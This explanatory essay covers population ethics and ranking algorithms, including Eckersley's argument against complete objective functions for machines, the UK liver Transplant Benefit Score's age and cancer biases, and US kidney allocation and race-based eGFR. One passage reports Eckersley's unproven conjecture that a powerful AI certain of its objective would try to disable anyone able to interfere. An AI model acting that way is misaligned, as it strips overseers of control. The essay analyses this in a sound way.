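If only harm to particular people counted, a government could leave its descendants a much worse world without doing anything wrong, provided its policies also changed which people were born. Most people would object to that, but their objection needs a basis other than harm to particular people. A focus on particular people also does not reliably avoid the repugnant conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, describes a case in which a life barely worth living is the best that each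 member of the larger population could have had. Someone who judges outcomes by their effect on individuals may then see no reason to prefer a smaller population of different, happier people.

Decisions about who will be born are hard to contest, because people who owe their existence to one have no ordinary grievance against it, and the people it prevented will never exist to complain. People already alive can complain, such as the women whom Chinese officials forced to have abortions. Formal rankings of populations do not cover such wrongs, because they assume "other things being equal".

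### A machine with gaps in its ranking

Peter Eckersley, a researcher at the non-profit Partnership on AI, applied these theorems to machines. An objective function, in the strict sense, ranks every possible outcome as better than, worse than or equal to every other. A machine that ranks populations this way must violate at least one of Arrhenius's conditions. Eckersley therefore argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives should not have such an objective function. His examples include autonomous weapons and systems that share out doctors' time or laboratory tests.

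Letting the machine learn its goal from human choices would not help. People who compared the populations in the four-step cycle two at a time might well approve every step, and the training data would then contain the contradiction. Eckersley also warns that some learning methods combine only the preferences of people who already exist, which could leave future people out.

His alternative is to build in uncertainty, for example by letting the machine leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two of the conditions must then be uncertain. Suppose the machine follows the first three comparisons in the table and leaves only the last unranked, between 2,000 billion people at 3 and 10 billion at 80. The first three already imply that the larger population is better, so the last pair is ranked too. The same happens if any other single comparison is left unranked. If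 two are left unranked, the remaining comparisons no longer form a cycle.

The machine could instead give each comparison a probability, such as 70 percent that one population is better and 30 percent that the other is. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four comparisons, so the chances of breaking each one must add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one must be 25 percent or more. In general, for a cycle of n conditions, at least one condition must have a chance of 1/n or more of being violated.

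Parfit had a similar idea about value itself. He thought some things, like the achievements of Einstein and Bach, would be only "imprecisely" comparable even if we knew all the facts. If each step towards a larger and slightly worse-off population were only imprecisely equal to the last, the steps would not add up to the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius is not sure this works, because Parfit's argument depends on the best things in life disappearing along the way, and the people in the final population might instead have just as many of them but much more pain.

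Leaving some populations unranked against each other does not satisfy the conditions either. Arrhenius allows incomplete rankings, but his conditions still require one population to be at least as good as another. A machine that cannot rank the two fails that requirement, though this is a weaker failure than recommending the wrong one. Eckersley's theorems measure how much of this kind of failure is unavoidable.

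The machine must still act when it reaches a gap. Eckersley lists several possibilities and admits that none is ideal:

- It could do nothing. But babies will be born anyway, so doing nothing in practice means keeping the current policy, as China long did with its one-child limit.
- It could ask a person. This gives the decision to someone who can answer for it, but that person has no better formula.
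- It could choose at random. Eckersley's argument for this is that the machine would not systematically favour one moral aim over the others. A couple refused permission for a child, however, would have no reason to examine or dispute. Repeated random choices could also produce a one-child limit one year and payments for large families the next.
- It could search for an option that is clearly better. This is the most attractive choice when such an option exists.

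A machine could combine the competing formulas if each were given a probability of being correct. It could choose the option most likely to be best if that option led by a fixed margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Someone would have to set the margin, and a small one could let the machine decide nearly everything without supervision.

Eckersley also thinks that certainty about its objective makes a machine dangerous. He conjectures that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disable anyone who could interfere with it, while an agent with uncertain objectives would usually tolerate the power of others. He doesn't prove either claim.

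### Ways around the problem

The most direct reply is to accept the repugnant conclusion. Michael Huemer argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that the theories designed to avoid it have even more counter-intuitive consequences, so we should give up the intuition against it. Zuber and colleagues mention that this intuition may be unreliable, because people cannot grasp very large numbers and may wrongly imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. All 29 of them agree that a theory should not be ruled out just because it leads to the repugnant conclusion, though not all of them accept the conclusion.

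A machine that followed the total view would be consistent, but its designers would have to accept the very repugnant conclusion and would be imposing a disputed moral theory on everyone. Eckersley calls it irresponsible to adopt such a principle while there is so little agreement.

Another reply is to give every plausible theory some weight, but total and average welfare have no common unit. Suppose a machine adds the total, in billions, to 20 times the average. Population A then scores 2,400 and Z scores 2,020, so the machine avoids the repugnant conclusion in this case. If Z doubles to 4,000 billion people, its score rises to 4,020, and the machine chooses it. An imaginary parliament in which delegates for each theory vote does not help if it produces a complete ranking, because the theorem applies to every complete ranking.

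Any useful limit on the machine would have to apply to the cumulative change, not just to each step, because small changes add up. Suppose each step lowers everyone's welfare by one percent and increases the number of people by two percent. Total welfare rises slightly each time, so a machine following the total view would approve every step. Starting from A, 436 steps lead to about 56,000 billion people at welfare 1.

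Arrhenius and colleagues propose to consider only populations of limited size instead. The theorems rely on populations that can grow without limit, and they argue that a ranking can satisfy the conditions if these apply only to sizes that could matter in practice. But one limit they suggest is 10^80, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe, and they allow a ranking identical to the total view up to that limit. Such a ranking would still place Z, with its 2,000 billion people, above A.

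A limit closer to what planners could achieve would exclude Z, but milder versions of the same disagreement would remain. Under the total view, 14 billion people at welfare 60 would also be better than 10 billion at 80.

The theories may sometimes agree on what to do, so nobody needs to choose between them. In an example from Arrhenius and colleagues, a government in a poor country invests in the education and status of young women, whose lives improve and who choose to have fewer children. Fewer people are born this century, but the smaller population slows climate change, which allows an even larger number of additional good lives later. Total and average welfare both rise, so theories that maximise either one favour the investment. But the example assumes that the effects are known. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2019), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, point out that governments make most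 such choices under uncertainty, which population ethics has largely ignored.

Agreement is less likely when the decision is about how many births there should be. On the total view, reducing a population from a billion to 700 million is an improvement only if the average life becomes about 43 percent better, whereas on the average view it is enough for the average life to become any better at all.

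In their joint statement, Zuber and colleagues call population ethics an "essential foundation" for public decisions that affect the world's future population. Some of them argue, however, that a theory's recommendations in realistic cases may matter more than its implications for impossible ones.

### Governments face the same theorem

Arrhenius's proofs hold whoever does the ranking, so a ministry would face the same problem as a machine. Eckersley applies his own argument to bureaucracies that follow rigid rules. Governments already face the problem in climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has asked whether society should promote total wellbeing, average wellbeing or something else, and warned that the answer would make a great difference.

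A government does not have to write down a complete ranking, though. Ministers can decide one case at a time, and their successors can weigh the same considerations differently. This can hide contradictions as well as avoid them, but it also lets voters reject a choice without first proving that some formula is wrong. A legislature could keep that power over a machine by setting the weight given to each consideration for a few years at a time.

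A government can also set no target and let couples decide how many children to have. It will still influence births through taxes, childcare and housing, but no official will have to tell a particular woman that her child would make the population too large.

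## Deaths: the score that ranks patients for livers in the United Kingdom

A government can leave family size to couples, but somebody has to decide who receives a donated liver. Since 20 March 2018, the United Kingdom has used the National Liver Offering Scheme for livers from donors who died after a brain injury. The scheme ranks most adult patients by their Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two aims: to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The score serves the second aim much better than the first, which puts younger patients at a disadvantage.

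### From medical records to a ranking

When a liver becomes available, a computer makes two forecasts for each adult on the national list whose blood group and weight suit the donor. One is how long the patient would live without a transplant, and the other is how long they would live with this liver. The score is the difference, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The forecasts use 21 facts about the patient, including age and the type and severity of disease, and seven about the donor, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Because donors differ, the order of patients can change from one liver to the next.

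Both forecasts stop after five years. The British Liver Trust explains the score as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without the transplant. The calculation itself counts days of life within those five years, so nobody can score more than about 1,826. If S(t) is the predicted chance that the patient will be alive t days from now, then:

score = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ S_with(t) dt − ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ S_without(t) dt

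Each integral adds up the patient's chance of being alive on each day, which gives the expected number of days alive.

Statisticians estimated these chances with a standard method called Cox regression. It starts from a survival curve for a reference patient, and each fact about a real patient multiplies the risk of death by a fixed amount. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, describes the original reference patient as a 51-year-old man with alcoholic liver disease who was living at home and had certain blood results. If 80 percent of such men would survive a year on the list, a patient with twice their risk would have a 64 percent chance (0.8²) of surviving that long.

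The forecast without a transplant is harder to make, because most people on the list eventually receive a liver and nobody sees how long they would have lived without it. Doctors used to give livers mainly to the sickest patients, so the records of people close to death often ended with a transplant instead of a death. Uncorrected, these records make waiting look safer than it is, so the statisticians gave extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. But few patients were still waiting after two years, so there was little evidence for the last three years of the forecast.

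Hospitals often decline the computer's offers. In the scheme's first 90 months, a typical liver that went to named patients needed two offers, and one needed 18. Outside the first wave of Covid-19, the scheme directed 4,419 livers to adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and hospitals transplanted 2,389 of those livers into a patient named in an offer.

Doctors have more freedom in allocating livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because the nearest transplant centre chooses the recipient. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants over the same period. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement by a charity for people with a chronic disease of the bile ducts, calls them a lifeline for some patients who wait a long time under the national ranking. Doctors cannot change that ranking, but they can sometimes give these patients a liver allocated outside it.

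### How the five-year limit works against the young

Suppose that one liver suits two patients, aged 30 and 65, and that doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without the transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with it | 35 | 12 |
| Benefit, counting every year | 32 | 11 |
| Benefit, counting only the first five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

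The younger patient would gain almost three times as many years, but under the five-year limit the older one gets the liver. Doubling the limit would not change this, because the calculated benefit would then be seven years for the younger patient and nine for the older. The younger patient would get the liver only if the limit were longer than 14 years. Real forecasts use probabilities, so priority would shift more gradually as the limit increased, but a few more years of data might still do little to help younger patients.

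Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients* that about 85 percent of patients survive for five years after a transplant. Most groups are therefore forecast to live about four and a half of those five years with a new liver. If that number is nearly the same for everyone, differences in the score come mainly from how soon patients would die without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant had chosen benefit over need as the goal, but the five-year limit turned the score largely into a measure of need.

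To estimate the size of the effect, researchers calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed since 2002. They used the patients' ages and blood results, with representative values for the other inputs. The younger and older patients were equally ill according to the formula that Britain had previously used to measure severity.

| Median forecast | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
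|---|---|---|
| Days of life without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days of life with one, out of five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups differ by only 26 days after a transplant but by 598 days without one. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups, quotes one consequence, which is that some older people not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would have a higher predicted benefit than many younger people with severe disease.

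Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant. If so, the score's five-year limit is the main problem. The Edinburgh researchers are less sure, because the waiting-list records may be biased. If younger patients are in more danger than the model predicts, counting more years after the transplant would correct only part of the error.

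A patient group had warned of the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In a response that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, it said that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that young adults could lose a career or the chance of a family during a long wait. The designers had used five years because longer records were not readily available.

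The model's target variable does not match the scheme's aim. The model predicts days of life within five years, but the scheme is supposed to gain years of life in total. This mismatch is hard to find by checking the model's inputs, which were the focus of public explanations of the scheme. Someone could approve all 28 inputs without knowing that survival beyond five years after a transplant does not count.

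Even with a longer limit, the score would not reflect patients' poor quality of life while they wait unless it came with a higher risk of death. One person quoted in the joint response waited more than three years and became too ill to work. Another, who had a transplant at 41, had attacks of cholangitis, an inflammation of the bile ducts, at least twice a week.

### Correcting the score for cancer

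People with liver cancer made up 21 percent of the patients in a simulation based on the 2018–19 waiting list, but received only 12 percent of the transplants. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew attention to the cause. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, the model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without it.

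The designers had not programmed this in. They had built one model from the records of patients with cancer and another from the records of patients without it. The cancer patients may have been healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same imaginary patient through both.

Before the scheme began, NHS Blood and Transplant (2017) proposed a monitoring committee, with reports every three months at first, so that unintended consequences could be corrected. The committee noticed that cancer patients were getting few offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which brings together the country's specialists, set up a working group to re-estimate the model.

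The working group tested 14 versions of the score on 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations. The companion paper of results, also titled NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), shows that the rankings depended heavily on a technical detail. The model took account of the year patients joined the list, so the statisticians had to assign new patients to one of the years in the old records. Using the same data, cancer patients ranked first for 3 percent of livers when the statisticians chose the earliest year and 21 percent when they chose the latest.

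| Version of the score | Patients who died or became too ill | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first | Estimated years of life for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme as it then stood | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| New data, earliest single year | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
| New data, latest group of years | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
| Version recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

In this table, the version with the fewest deaths also produced the fewest years of life, and the version with the most years of life had the most deaths. The working group rejected both because of how they treated cancer patients. Neither of the scheme's stated aims determined what share of livers those patients ought to receive, so the group had to judge that itself. It also replaced the reference survival curves, which came from the waiting list, with curves based on published research, because the original curves did not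 match what doctors saw in practice.

In a simulation of the recommended, corrected version, patients aged 17 to 49 received 131 livers, down from 156 in the year studied, while patients in their sixties received 240, up from 208. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have recognised how severe the age bias was. The developers did know the direction of the change, since the results paper says that more livers would go to older patients because cancer patients tend to be older.

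The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, almost three years after the working group was formed. The untested change of September 2019, which went in unnoticed with updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes, was reversed much faster. Undoing a software change restores a ranking everyone has already accepted, whereas a new model moves livers from one group of patients to another.

NHS Blood and Transplant later set the weight for being in hospital to zero, although statistical tests had linked this factor to survival. The monitoring committee and senior members of the advisory group had discussed the change first. Experts can therefore overrule the formula for everyone, even though a surgeon cannot do so for one patient.

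### Did the scheme save lives?

The main evidence in its favour comes from Allen and colleagues, several of whom helped to design or run the scheme. Besides running simulations, they compared national transplant register data from before and after the change. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years (p<0.0001), and patients lived significantly longer after joining the list (p=0.005). Survival after transplantation did not worsen, although more livers went to patients who would soon have died without them.

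Those two years ended in March 2020, so the pandemic had little effect on the result. Longer records are less favourable. NHS Blood and Transplant's 90-month review, published in October 2025, gives the range across the yearly groups of new patients.

| Patients who died or became too ill for a transplant | Before the scheme | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining the list | 10–11% | 6–12% |
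| Within two years of joining the list | 12–14% | 9–14% |

The best year under the scheme was much better than any year before it, but the worst was no better than before. The supply of livers explains some of this variation. The share of patients who received a transplant within a year ranged from 59 to 74 percent, and when fewer people receive a liver, more will die however the computer ranks them. The pandemic also closed several transplant centres for a time, and for more than three months in 2020 hospitals could give a liver to any urgent patient instead of the one the scheme had named.

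Comparing outcomes before and after also cannot separate the effect of the score from that of another change made on the same day, when livers that had gone first to the local centre became available to patients across the country. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from this wider sharing, or from a better measure of need, and that forecasts of survival after a transplant contributed little. NHS Blood and Transplant made both changes across the whole country at once. It could have measured the effect of each if it had introduced national sharing first and the score a year later, or started in some regions before others.

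Simulations avoid this difficulty because they apply different rules to the same patients and donors, but they leave out much of what happens in hospitals. When the working group simulated the existing scheme for 2018–19, it got 49 deaths and removals from the list, compared with the 61 that actually occurred. The simulated figure may have been lower because the simulation did not reproduce all the refusals and local decisions that determine where a liver goes.

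The 2018 reform as a whole probably prevented some deaths, at least at first. The evidence is much weaker on whether the Transplant Benefit Score did better than a simpler measure of need would have done with the same national list.

The effect on waiting times is clearer. BBC News reported in 2023 that before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap had since grown nearly fourfold, to 156 days, although the headline was that young people wait four times longer. Younger patients already waited longer under the old system, so the scheme cannot be responsible for the whole gap, but the Edinburgh results are a good reason to think it caused much of the increase.

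### Sarah Meredith's score

Sarah Meredith joined the waiting list in July 2021 with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis. She moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital and kept her phone switched on for the call. Two years later she was 31, in pain every day and still waiting.

Narayanan and colleagues retell a November 2023 Financial Times report about Meredith, who found out by accident that a score would decide her place on the list. Patients already on the list when the scheme began could expect a letter about it, according to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, but Meredith joined three years later. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how the score worked. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand it.

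She eventually found a web application built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who was one of the score's critics. It calculates the score from a patient's details, and she used it to see how strongly her age counted against her. She did not need to understand Cox regression, because a patient can learn a great deal by changing one number, such as her age, and seeing how the score changes.

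But she could not act on what she had learned, because no doctor could override her score and there was no process for appealing against it. Her hospital could keep her test results up to date, since the ranking depends on them, but correct data would not help someone whose complaint was about the formula.

The United Kingdom has a National Appeals Panel for liver patients, but it decides whether people who do not meet the usual criteria can join the waiting list, not how they are ranked on it. A transplant centre applies on the patient's behalf, the other centres each have one vote, and four votes in favour are normally enough. Between 2011 and 2020 the panel approved 128 of 149 appeals. Approval gives non-emergency patients a place on the list but no special priority, so someone with a low score could win an appeal and then wait for years.

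In the simulation of the version that the working group recommended, 38 percent of patients aged 17 to 39 received a liver, compared with 63 percent of those in their sixties. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were, but this seems too strong given how many younger patients received livers in the simulation.

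### The argument over age

The scheme's defenders think preventing deaths on the list should come first. Olive McGowan, chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that livers must go to those most in need. On this view, a younger patient who waits an extra five months and then has a successful transplant has suffered less than an older patient who dies in the meantime. Death rates on the list became about equal across age groups after the scheme began, which gives this view some support.

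Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, replies that younger patients get worse while they wait, which makes a successful operation less likely, and that some of them die. He also thinks it matters that many of them were born with their disease or developed it early in life. A survival forecast doesn't account for how someone became ill. A committee could add that consideration, but would then have to decide how many days of predicted life to deduct for drinking.

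Raj and colleagues defended the score's treatment of cancer in a reply in The Lancet, which a reader summarises in a comment below the article by Narayanan and colleagues. According to the summary, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify making some of them wait, but it does not explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient's record should lengthen the survival forecast. The commenter also points out that the old system ranked patients by a statistical formula too, so the dispute is about which formula to use.

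Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any change to help one group would disadvantage another. That is true when the number of livers is fixed, and the cancer correction is an example. But the present formula also helps some groups and disadvantages others, so this trade-off is not a reason to keep it.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the age bias. NHS Blood and Transplant could collect better data over longer periods, require the ages of recipients to stay close to an agreed distribution, or remove age from the calculation. They like the last idea least, because removing a sensitive input often fails to remove the bias. It could also lead to more deaths, because if older patients really do die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, the score would miss some of the people in most danger. Counting every future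 year of life would favour the young instead, and American kidney planners ran into legal problems over age discrimination when they proposed something similar.

In September 2025 a review committee recommended that the scheme stop using age as an "unadjusted variable", according to PSC Support's response to the draft proposals. The committee also proposed a public calculator, a process for patients to appeal against their priority, and a score based on need that could include measures of quality of life. PSC Support welcomed the proposals but was alarmed that some changes agreed earlier had not happened after more than five years.

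A score based on need would abandon the goal that NHS Blood and Transplant chose for the scheme. The practical change might be smaller than it sounds, because the five-year limit had already made the score mostly a measure of need. A measure of need that includes the risk of death could still favour older patients, depending on how the designers adjust for age.

The decision belongs to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers. *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the organisation's statisticians were still working out what the recommendations would do. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation, but gave no date for a new score. Rowe had served on the group that prepared the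 cancer correction and had also co-written the criticism of the score in *The Lancet*.

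## Deaths: how the United States built and corrected its kidney ranking

Sarah Meredith learned only by accident that a score ranked her for a liver, but American kidney patients could argue about their ranking before it took effect. For about ten years, surgeons, statisticians and patients debated a new rule in public, and patients helped defeat the first proposal. The final rule was fairer than the old one. But the debate did not change a formula that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. By 2024, the agencies that distribute organs were also skipping the ranking for nearly one organ in five.

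### A choice that medicine cannot make

About 94,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Unlike liver patients, they can turn to dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood for about 12 hours a week. But a fifth of dialysis patients die in their first year of treatment, according to David Robinson, the scholar who studied the kidney rules.

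Dialysis was itself scarce at first. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had four machines and far more patients than they could treat. Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book* describes how doctors decided who was medically suitable, then a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose among those patients. The committee had no clear rules and reportedly favoured men with families to support, and a public outcry ended it. Robinson still admires its honesty in treating the choice as an ethical one that doctors had no special authority to make.

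In the early 1970s Congress ended the need to choose who got dialysis by paying for everyone who needed it, but it could not do the same for kidney transplants. When a new drug made transplants between strangers practical in the 1980s, Congress ordered a national computer system to match organs with patients on "medical criteria". Medical facts can show who would benefit from a kidney, but there are far too few kidneys for all of those people. Robinson calls the resulting scores a "moral anesthetic", because it is easier to say that one patient had more points than to say that another must go without.

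### Counting every year of life

By 2003 the ranking was wasting kidneys. It often gave a young donor's kidney to an old patient who would not live long enough to make full use of it, and an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would later need another.

The planners first proposed maximising "life years from transplant", or LYFT. For each kidney, a computer would estimate how long each suitable patient would live with it and how long they would live on dialysis, and the patient with the largest difference would come first. Unlike the British liver score, LYFT had no five-year limit, so it strongly favoured the young.

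In February 2007 several hundred people met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the proposal. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the system but does not run it, had simulated the effects. *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) reports the results in a transcript of a panel on Robinson's book of the same name. People in their twenties would receive 23 percent of kidneys instead of 7 percent, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

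Robinson says in a talk published by the research institute Data & Society that every speaker before Clive Grawe was a medical doctor or held a PhD. Grawe was a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys. He ran marathons and had taken good care of himself for decades. Because he had kept his kidneys working into his fifties, LYFT would rank him behind people whose kidneys had failed at thirty. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

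Many doctors liked LYFT because it gave a year of life the same value whoever lived it. Its opponents cared more about giving each patient a fair chance. They also objected that it favoured patients with no other illnesses, who tended to be richer and whiter and to have had better medical care. Poorer access to care is part of the reason kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, and it would also have moved many Black patients down LYFT's ranking.

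LYFT remained the main proposal until about 2009, when the planners dropped it, partly because of objections like Grawe's. The next plan, called 20/80, kept each age group's chance of getting a kidney roughly the same and changed only who got which kidney. The best 20 percent of kidneys would go to the youngest and healthiest 20 percent of patients. Stanford HAI explains that the rest would go to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The government opposed this plan as age discrimination.

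### The rule since December 2014

The compromise that took effect on 4 December 2014 kept the first part of 20/80 and dropped the second. It grades kidneys by the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which runs from 0 to 100 percent. A low score means the kidney should last longer than most. Kidneys that score 20 percent or less go first to the youngest and healthiest patients, whom the planners expect to live longest. For other kidneys, the order depends mainly on waiting time.

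Suppose a healthy 30-year-old has waited two years and a 65-year-old with diabetes has waited five. The younger patient comes first for a kidney that scores 10 percent, but the older one comes first for a kidney that scores 50 percent. The order can change because children, patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, and patients near the donor get extra priority.

The planners also redefined waiting time. It used to begin when a doctor put the patient on the list, which favored people with good access to care. Since 2014, patients on dialysis have received credit from the day they started it, even if they joined the list years later. Robinson's figures show that the gap in transplant rates between racial groups narrowed greatly after the change.

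By his account, the debate had "sort of worn down" the participants until they accepted an imperfect compromise. The delay harmed patients because the old rule kept sending young kidneys to people who could not use them fully and kept counting waiting time from the date of listing. While the argument lasted, someone who started dialysis in 2007 but reached the list only in 2010 stayed three years behind a patient whose better care had got them listed in 2007. The planners might have corrected waiting time first and settled the dispute about age later.

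Robinson also found hardly any mention of geography in thousands of pages of documents from the debate, although the donation zone where patients lived affected their chance of a kidney more than any other factor that should have been irrelevant. The zones changed only after Miriam Holman sued over a lung in 2017, and the courts forced that change within days. Kidney allocation switched to circles around the donor hospital in 2021.

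### When the waiting starts

Patients can begin to collect waiting time before they need dialysis, once a blood test puts their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) at 20 or below. The eGFR is an estimate of how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size.

Doctors rarely measure the kidneys' filtration rate directly. They measure creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and use a formula to estimate the rate from it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first widely used formula, from 1999, raised the estimate for Black patients by 21 percent on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. A later formula raised it by 16 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that some of the supporting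 studies included few Black patients.

The next table follows a Black woman whose unadjusted result falls by two points a year and whose hospital puts her on the list as soon as she qualifies. The 16 percent adjustment multiplies her result by 1.159.

| Date | Result without the adjustment | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2018 | 22.0 | 25.5 |
| 1 March 2019 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| 1 March 2020 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
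| Mid-July 2020 | 17.3 | 20.0 |

An otherwise identical white patient would start to collect waiting time on 1 March 2019. Under the 16 percent adjustment, the Black patient starts more than 16 months later. The 21 percent adjustment would delay her by almost 21 months. She loses more time if her kidneys decline more slowly. If they declined by one point a year, the 16 percent adjustment would delay her by two years and nine months.

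Laboratories usually printed the lower result alongside the higher one. But the adjustment was made one step before the ranking, so people debating how much waiting time should count could easily miss the formula that determined when waiting time began. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the index of kidney quality also took account of the donor's race until October 2024.

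Some specialists saw removing race from the kidney-function formula as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others thought a yes-or-no question about race was itself poor science. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. They found that the usual estimates matched direct measurements poorly, and that patients reached the threshold of 20 sooner without the race adjustment. Any estimate from creatinine will be wrong for some patients, but multiplying every Black patient's result by the same number always pushed the start of waiting later.

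### Giving back the lost time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the ranking rules, required hospitals to use a race-neutral formula from 27 July 2022. The change did not help Black patients whose waiting time had already started late. In December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to correct their records. Under OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, every kidney programme had to tell all its patients about the change, search its list for Black patients whose waiting time had started late, and apply to backdate that time, all between 5 January 2023 and 3 January 2024.

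If the hospital in the example found a laboratory report from 1 March 2019, it could move the start of the woman's waiting time to that date. On 5 January 2023, her waiting time would rise from about two and a half years to almost four.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. According to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), they studied 181,314 people waiting for kidneys and found that 21,119 had been credited with extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years. A quarter of these patients gained about three years or more, and one gained 21 years. Since the usual wait is three to five years, such gains can move a patient far up the list.

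The researchers compared transplant rates after January 2023 with the trend before it. The rate for Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.1 a month. The rate for everyone else fell at the same pace, so the later decline probably had little to do with the policy. The sudden jump among Black candidates alone is hard to explain without the policy, though something else could have changed at the same time.

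Other patients' transplant rate did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, took this as a sign that the policy had not harmed them. A kidney can go to only one person, but the overall transplant rate was rising, which could have allowed for the extra transplants. There are more than twice as many other patients, so if they had lost all of those transplants, their rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000. The study's confidence interval, from 1.8 fewer transplants to 0.7 more, rules out a loss that large but not a smaller one.

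### Why most Black candidates received no correction

Khazanchi was surprised that fewer than a third of Black candidates received extra time. Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found a similar share in the policy's first year, 32 percent of Black candidates' listings (Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*).

Patients who first learn of their disease when their kidneys fail had lost no waiting time, because they go straight to dialysis, which starts their waiting time whatever their race. Many others may have lost time but could not prove it. The hospital needed an old blood test from the period when the patient's unadjusted result was already 20 or less and the adjusted one was still higher. For the woman in the example, that means a test between March 2019 and July 2020. She might have had one at a clinic, an emergency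 department or a commercial laboratory whose records her transplant hospital could not see.

Obayemi and colleagues studied 274 patients at Northwestern Medicine whom the national system had identified for review. Northwestern is the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The hospital obtained extra time for 109 of the patients and could find no qualifying test for 104. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. In studies at two other hospitals, 26 and 54 percent of patients gained time.

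Schold notes that people with better access to care probably had more old tests to find. The correction was therefore least likely to reach Black patients who had seen doctors least often. It also did not help those who never got onto the list. Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients a guide to tracing old results. The network could instead have given everyone a standard credit, since earlier modelling had put the median delay at 1.9 years. But that would have given credit to patients who had lost no time and too little to those who had lost a decade.

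### Skipping the list

Extra waiting time helps a patient only if the organisations that offer kidneys follow the list. The country's 56 organ procurement organisations recover organs from dead donors and are supposed to offer them in the computer's order. Increasingly, they have bypassed that order and offered a kidney directly to a transplant centre that they expect to accept it. The centre can then give the kidney to any of its patients, a choice British liver surgeons don't have. Centres whose patients ranked higher may never learn that a kidney was available.

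Wilkerson (2025) reports in *AOOS Workgroup Update* that such "allocation out of sequence" rose from about 1 percent in 2019 to about 18 percent in 2024. The problem was worse for kidneys, and Yu and colleagues found that 22.6 percent of kidney transplants from dead donors in 2024 were out of sequence.

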